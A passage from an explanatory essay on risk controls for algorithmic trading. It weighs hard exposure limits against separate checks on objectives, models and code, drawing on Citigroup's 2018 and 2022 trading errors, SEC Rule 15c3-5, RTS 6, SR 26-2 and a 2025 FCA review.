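|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | Ask the owner which outcomes are unacceptable; put limits on price and time in the instruction | Orders match the instruction, but the owner objects to them | Rewrite the instruction and have the owner approve it |
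| Model error | Independent validation; smaller positions under uncertainty | Costs, volumes or losses fall outside the predicted range | Correct the assumption and reconsider every position that relied on it |
| Execution fault | Second reviewer; staged release | Orders sent do not match orders received | Isolate the faulty part, then correct the code or installation |
| Ordinary loss | Enough capital to survive the expected range of losses | None, because results stay within that range | None |

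Reviewers can best check a program's goal by asking which results its owner would accept, rather than examining its wording. Before the futures sale of May 2010, a reviewer could have asked whether the company would accept finishing in 20 minutes, or selling at 5% below the starting price. An owner can then program the answers as limits on price and time, but the two limits can conflict. If a program may not sell more than 2% below the starting price and the market falls 10%, the owner keeps most of the position and its risk. The owner therefore has to decide beforehand which limit the program should drop if it can't meet both.

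For models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a mistake, the independence to report it and the influence to get it corrected. A firm can also reduce its positions before it knows whether a model is wrong. One simple rule is to keep the position proportional to the expected return. In the earlier example, a losing year raised the chance that a strategy was worthless from 10% to 33%, so the firm would cut its position from 90% of full size to 67%. If the strategy is sound, the firm gives up some profit while it gathers evidence.

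Smaller positions would have done little to protect Knight, because its router kept trading however small the original order was. Execution faults call for checks on the software and its installation, and for the continuous comparison of incoming and outgoing orders that Knight lacked. RTS 6 also requires firms to record what changed in their trading software, when it changed, who made the change and who approved it, which would help an investigator identify a faulty update.

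The last column of the table gives the best argument for treating the causes separately, because a repair for the wrong cause can make a loss worse, as Knight's did.

### The case for hard limits

The opposing view is that nobody can list every fault in advance, so a firm should first ensure that no fault can cost more than the firm can afford. A hard limit on exposure blocks an excessive order even if nobody knows why the program sent it. In the earlier example of a $10 million loss with two faults, such a limit alone would have saved $9 million, more than repairing either fault would have.

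US law requires limits of this kind under SEC Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, which was adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Orders accumulate too quickly for the firm to find the cause before acting.

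The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires two kinds of automatic financial check. One rejects orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold. The other rejects orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, or that seem to be duplicates.

One of the SEC's examples helps show why a broker needs both a cap on order value and a check against the current market price. Someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 mistakenly enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so the cap would allow or block both, but the price check would catch the mistake.

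These checks have to act before an order reaches the exchange. The rule ended naked access, in which some brokers let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identity without any checks. The broker must also keep direct control of its financial limits, because a customer who controlled them would be policing itself. The broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply.

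Shutdown controls are the other general safeguard. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The European Commission added that the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Without that knowledge, staff must either stop everything or search for the source while it continues to trade. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that stops a program halfway through may still have a large position to sell.

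### What stopped Citigroup's basket

In May 2022, Citigroup mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million. The case is a good test of hard limits because the FCA traced how much of the order each control stopped.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single stocks blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
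| Controls suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The values do not add up to exactly $444 billion because of rounding. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

The firm sold only 0.3% of the basket, which partly supports the case for hard limits. They blocked a little over half of the basket, but the algorithm's slow schedule and the trader's cancellation kept most of the remainder off the market. The firm still sold about 24 times as much as it intended, and by the time the trader cancelled, 283 of the 284 orders that began the day's schedule had traded at least partly.

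The trader also passed two final warnings. The basket exceeded a $100 million threshold that the trader could override, but because market data was missing, the trader saw only a message that the total value could not be found. A last confirmation box then showed the correct remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", where a block would have stopped the order.

Citigroup already had two suitable blocks, but neither applied to this order. Its New York desk capped the value of a whole basket. In London, the firm blocked any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily volume if the order went straight to the market, but not if it went through an algorithm. The FCA found that either block would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup's failure was therefore in where it applied its blocks, which supports the case for limits.

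The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, separately fined the firm £33.9 million. According to 11KBW (2024), barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA criticised both the limits and the testing. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and a test that followed a trade through all of them could have exposed the gaps.

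Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had capped baskets at $4 billion, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and extended the 95% volume limit to orders sent through algorithms. These changes would stop another $444 billion basket, but probably not a trader who typed $580 million instead of $58 million, since that basket is far below the new cap and would trigger only a warning that the trader could override.

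None of the immediate changes listed by the FCA altered the screen where the trader confused two fields, although the firm later carried out a much larger review. If a firm changes only its limits, traders can keep making the same mistake at sizes the limits allow.

### Setting a limit requires a goal and a model

A hard limit applies to an order regardless of its cause, but the person who sets it has to understand both the owner's goal and the market. The maximum acceptable loss depends on the goal, and estimating the chance that a given position will exceed that loss requires a model of the market. If either the goal or the model is wrong, the limit will be wrong too.

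Rule 15c3-5 leaves these judgements to the broker. The SEC expects a broker to base each customer's threshold on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to adjust it as these change. Some firms that commented on the proposal worried that a check for duplicates would reject genuine orders. The SEC replied that brokers could set the check according to how each customer normally trades.

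The rule also lets brokers use a model to calculate exposure. Brokers must count orders when they enter them, not when they fill. However, some strategies place many orders that rarely fill, so the SEC allows brokers to discount open orders using a reasonable model of how likely they are to trade. A broker with a $10 million limit that expects 5% of its open orders to fill could have $200 million of orders in the market. If 50% filled in a crash before the broker could cancel the rest, it would have $100 million of exposure, ten times its limit.

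The limit would have failed because of a model error. The SEC anticipated this problem and told brokers to monitor the accuracy of such models, so hard limits do not entirely replace checks specific to models. Citigroup's outdated threshold for price movements had a similar weakness. It suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that the earlier, lower setting would have suspended more.

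### Slow losses and a limit that started a loss

Hard limits on orders do little to prevent losses that build up slowly. In the earlier example of a backtest that underestimated trading costs, the firm lost about 1.3% a year. On a $100 million portfolio, that is roughly $5,000 per trading day, and every order could be ordinary in size and price. AXA Rosenberg's coding error lasted more than two years without causing a trade that a limit would obviously have blocked.

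A firm can also limit its total loss, but a steady loss of 1.3% a year would take 17 years to reach a limit of 20%. A tighter limit stops more good strategies. Suppose a firm stops any strategy that falls 10% below its starting value, and that returns are normal with a standard deviation of 10% a year, the risk-free rate is zero, and bet sizes stay constant. In the first year, the limit would stop about 32% of worthless strategies and about 9% of strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. It would miss most model errors in that year, and it wouldn't identify the ones it caught.

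A limit can even help cause a loss, as one did at Citigroup in May 2018. According to the PRA, a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number of shares at the day's closing price. The two orders should have offset each other.

The exchange did not accept single orders above €20 million, so it rejected both the purchase and the sale. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and split the order into two smaller ones, but only the first, for 2,000,000 shares, reached the closing auction in time. They did not see the alert for the sale until after the auction. Citigroup had therefore bought 2,000,000 shares with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

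The exchange's limit worked as designed. The fault was in Citigroup's systems, which could not split the orders to fit the limit and did not show staff that the two alerts belonged together. Still, the case shows that stopping an order is not always safe, because blocking one of two offsetting trades leaves the firm with a risk it did not have before.

After this loss, Citigroup changed how its trading system carried out orders, to avoid breaching exchange limits. It also restricted what traders could ask the system to do, barring orders without a price limit unless a senior head of trading approved them. The firm could choose these changes only because it had worked out what went wrong.

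### Time for diagnosis

People who favour hard limits can accept that a limit does not identify what to repair, but they reply that it gives the firm time to find out. In the SEC's example, a program enters $6 million of orders a second. Citigroup's trader took about 15 minutes to discover and cancel the mistaken basket. At the rate in the SEC's example, a program would enter $5.4 billion of orders in that time. A $12 million cap would stop it in two seconds, and the firm could then spend a day reading its logs without sending more orders.

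This is a good reply for fast losses. Stopping trading first also makes a correct diagnosis more likely, since staff do not have to experiment on a live system. If Knight had stopped all its orders first, its mistaken repair would have cost much less, and a test order might have exposed the mistake.

The time a hard limit gives the firm is useful only if the firm uses it to find the fault. Suppose a program hits its daily loss limit of $2 million, and its owner restarts it every morning without finding the bug. After five such days the owner will have lost $10 million, even though the limit worked each time. Hard limits deserve priority where a fault could ruin the firm in minutes, but the firm still needs to diagnose the fault before it restarts the program. For slow losses, independent checks on goals, models and code matter more, because the losses don't trigger a limit and the firm has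 plenty of time to investigate.

The Federal Reserve's guidance combines the two approaches. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, but if an urgent need makes that impossible, they may start with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The limits contain the damage from a possible model error while the bank validates the model to find any errors.

### How current rules divide the work

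The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on models at banks from April 2011 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

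SR 26-2 covers model errors most thoroughly. It recommends testing a model on data that its developers did not use, comparing forecasts with results, and monitoring the model as markets change. Its definition of a model excludes rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. That probably excludes an order router like Knight's, since counting shares requires no such theory.

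The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve calls novel and rapidly evolving, so banks have to decide for themselves how to control a language model that trades. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

RTS 6 concentrates on the behaviour of trading software. A firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each release or substantial update. Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. These requirements largely target execution faults. The tests must also cover stressed markets, which could expose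 some model errors, but their main purpose is to prevent disorderly trading, so an algorithm that loses money without disrupting the market could still pass.

| Rule or guidance | Misspecified objective | Model error | Execution fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | Blocks the order if it exceeds a threshold or looks mistaken | Does the same; also expects brokers to monitor models that discount open orders | Does the same |
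| SR 26-2 | Recommends a clear statement of the model's purpose | Main subject | Covers errors within a model, but not simple rule-based software |
| RTS 6 | Requires tests for unintended behaviour | Requires tests in stressed markets | Main subject |

None of these texts clearly requires anyone to review whether the goal is right. SR 26-2 comes closest, saying that good development generally begins with a statement of purpose and that business managers may question a model when its results surprise them. It also warns that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it. A reviewer who follows this advice will check whether the model suits its purpose but need not ask whether that purpose serves the owner.

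The wording of RTS 6 is more ambiguous. It requires a firm's methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This covers only execution faults if "unintended" means contrary to the specification, but it also covers misspecified objectives if the word means contrary to what the owner wanted. The tests that follow concern software and market conditions, so the narrower reading seems more natural. RTS 6 also exempts an algorithm from its testing rules if it only decides what to buy or sell and people carry out the orders by hand. A program with a badly chosen goal could therefore be exempt.

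A reasonable explanation for the gap is that these rules exist mainly to protect markets and the financial system, and a regulator has no obvious right to tell an owner how much risk to want. But a regulator could require a firm to record its goal and the outcomes it would reject, and the regulator would not have to judge either.

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms shows how RTS 6 works in practice. All ten had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market, but their testing varied more. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and in some cases nobody had clear responsibility for the controls. The FCA listed recording each algorithm's objective as good practice, not a requirement.

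The FCA asked two of the ten firms it reviewed for attestations, which are formal statements about meeting its requirements (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The review suggests that firms find it easier to install limits than to test well, though ten firms are a small sample and the FCA published no figures on their losses.

### The data that would settle the matter

The dispute is partly about facts that nobody has published. Regulators would need a large set of incident records showing every fault behind each incident, the controls in place, the control that stopped it, and the loss up to that point. If, for example, hard limits stopped 90 of 100 execution faults, 50 of 100 misspecified objectives and 10 of 100 model errors before the loss exceeded what the firm could accept, firms would have good reason to spend more on separate checks for objectives and models. If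 the limits stopped about 85 of each kind, separate checks would add much less protection against large losses.

The set of incidents would have to include near misses. The public knows about Citigroup's limits because they failed to stop all of the basket. If a basket cap had cancelled it at 08:56, there would have been no loss, no fine and probably no published notice. A collection of famous losses will therefore make hard limits look less effective than they are.

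An evaluation of safeguards should count how often the same fault returns. Otherwise, a limit that stops the same bug ten times would look more successful than a repair that prevents it from happening again. Reviewers should classify the causes before they learn the size of the loss, since a large loss may encourage them to find more faults.

Existing measures of controls are a poor substitute for estimating how much money each control would save. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that would make the $444 billion error four years later. According to the PRA, they found four badly designed and rated the overall effectiveness of controls at 79%. That is the share of the 19 without a design problem, so the rating apparently gave every control equal weight. A score like this can't show the savings from each control, and it may leave out a control the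 business never had.

Even a good set of incidents would need careful comparison, because firms with strict limits may also have better programmers. The ten firms in the FCA's review offer one way around this. All had adequate limits but differed in how well they tested, so comparing their later incidents could indicate what testing adds once limits are in place. Ten firms are too few for a reliable answer, but a regulator could make the same comparison across all the trading firms it supervises.
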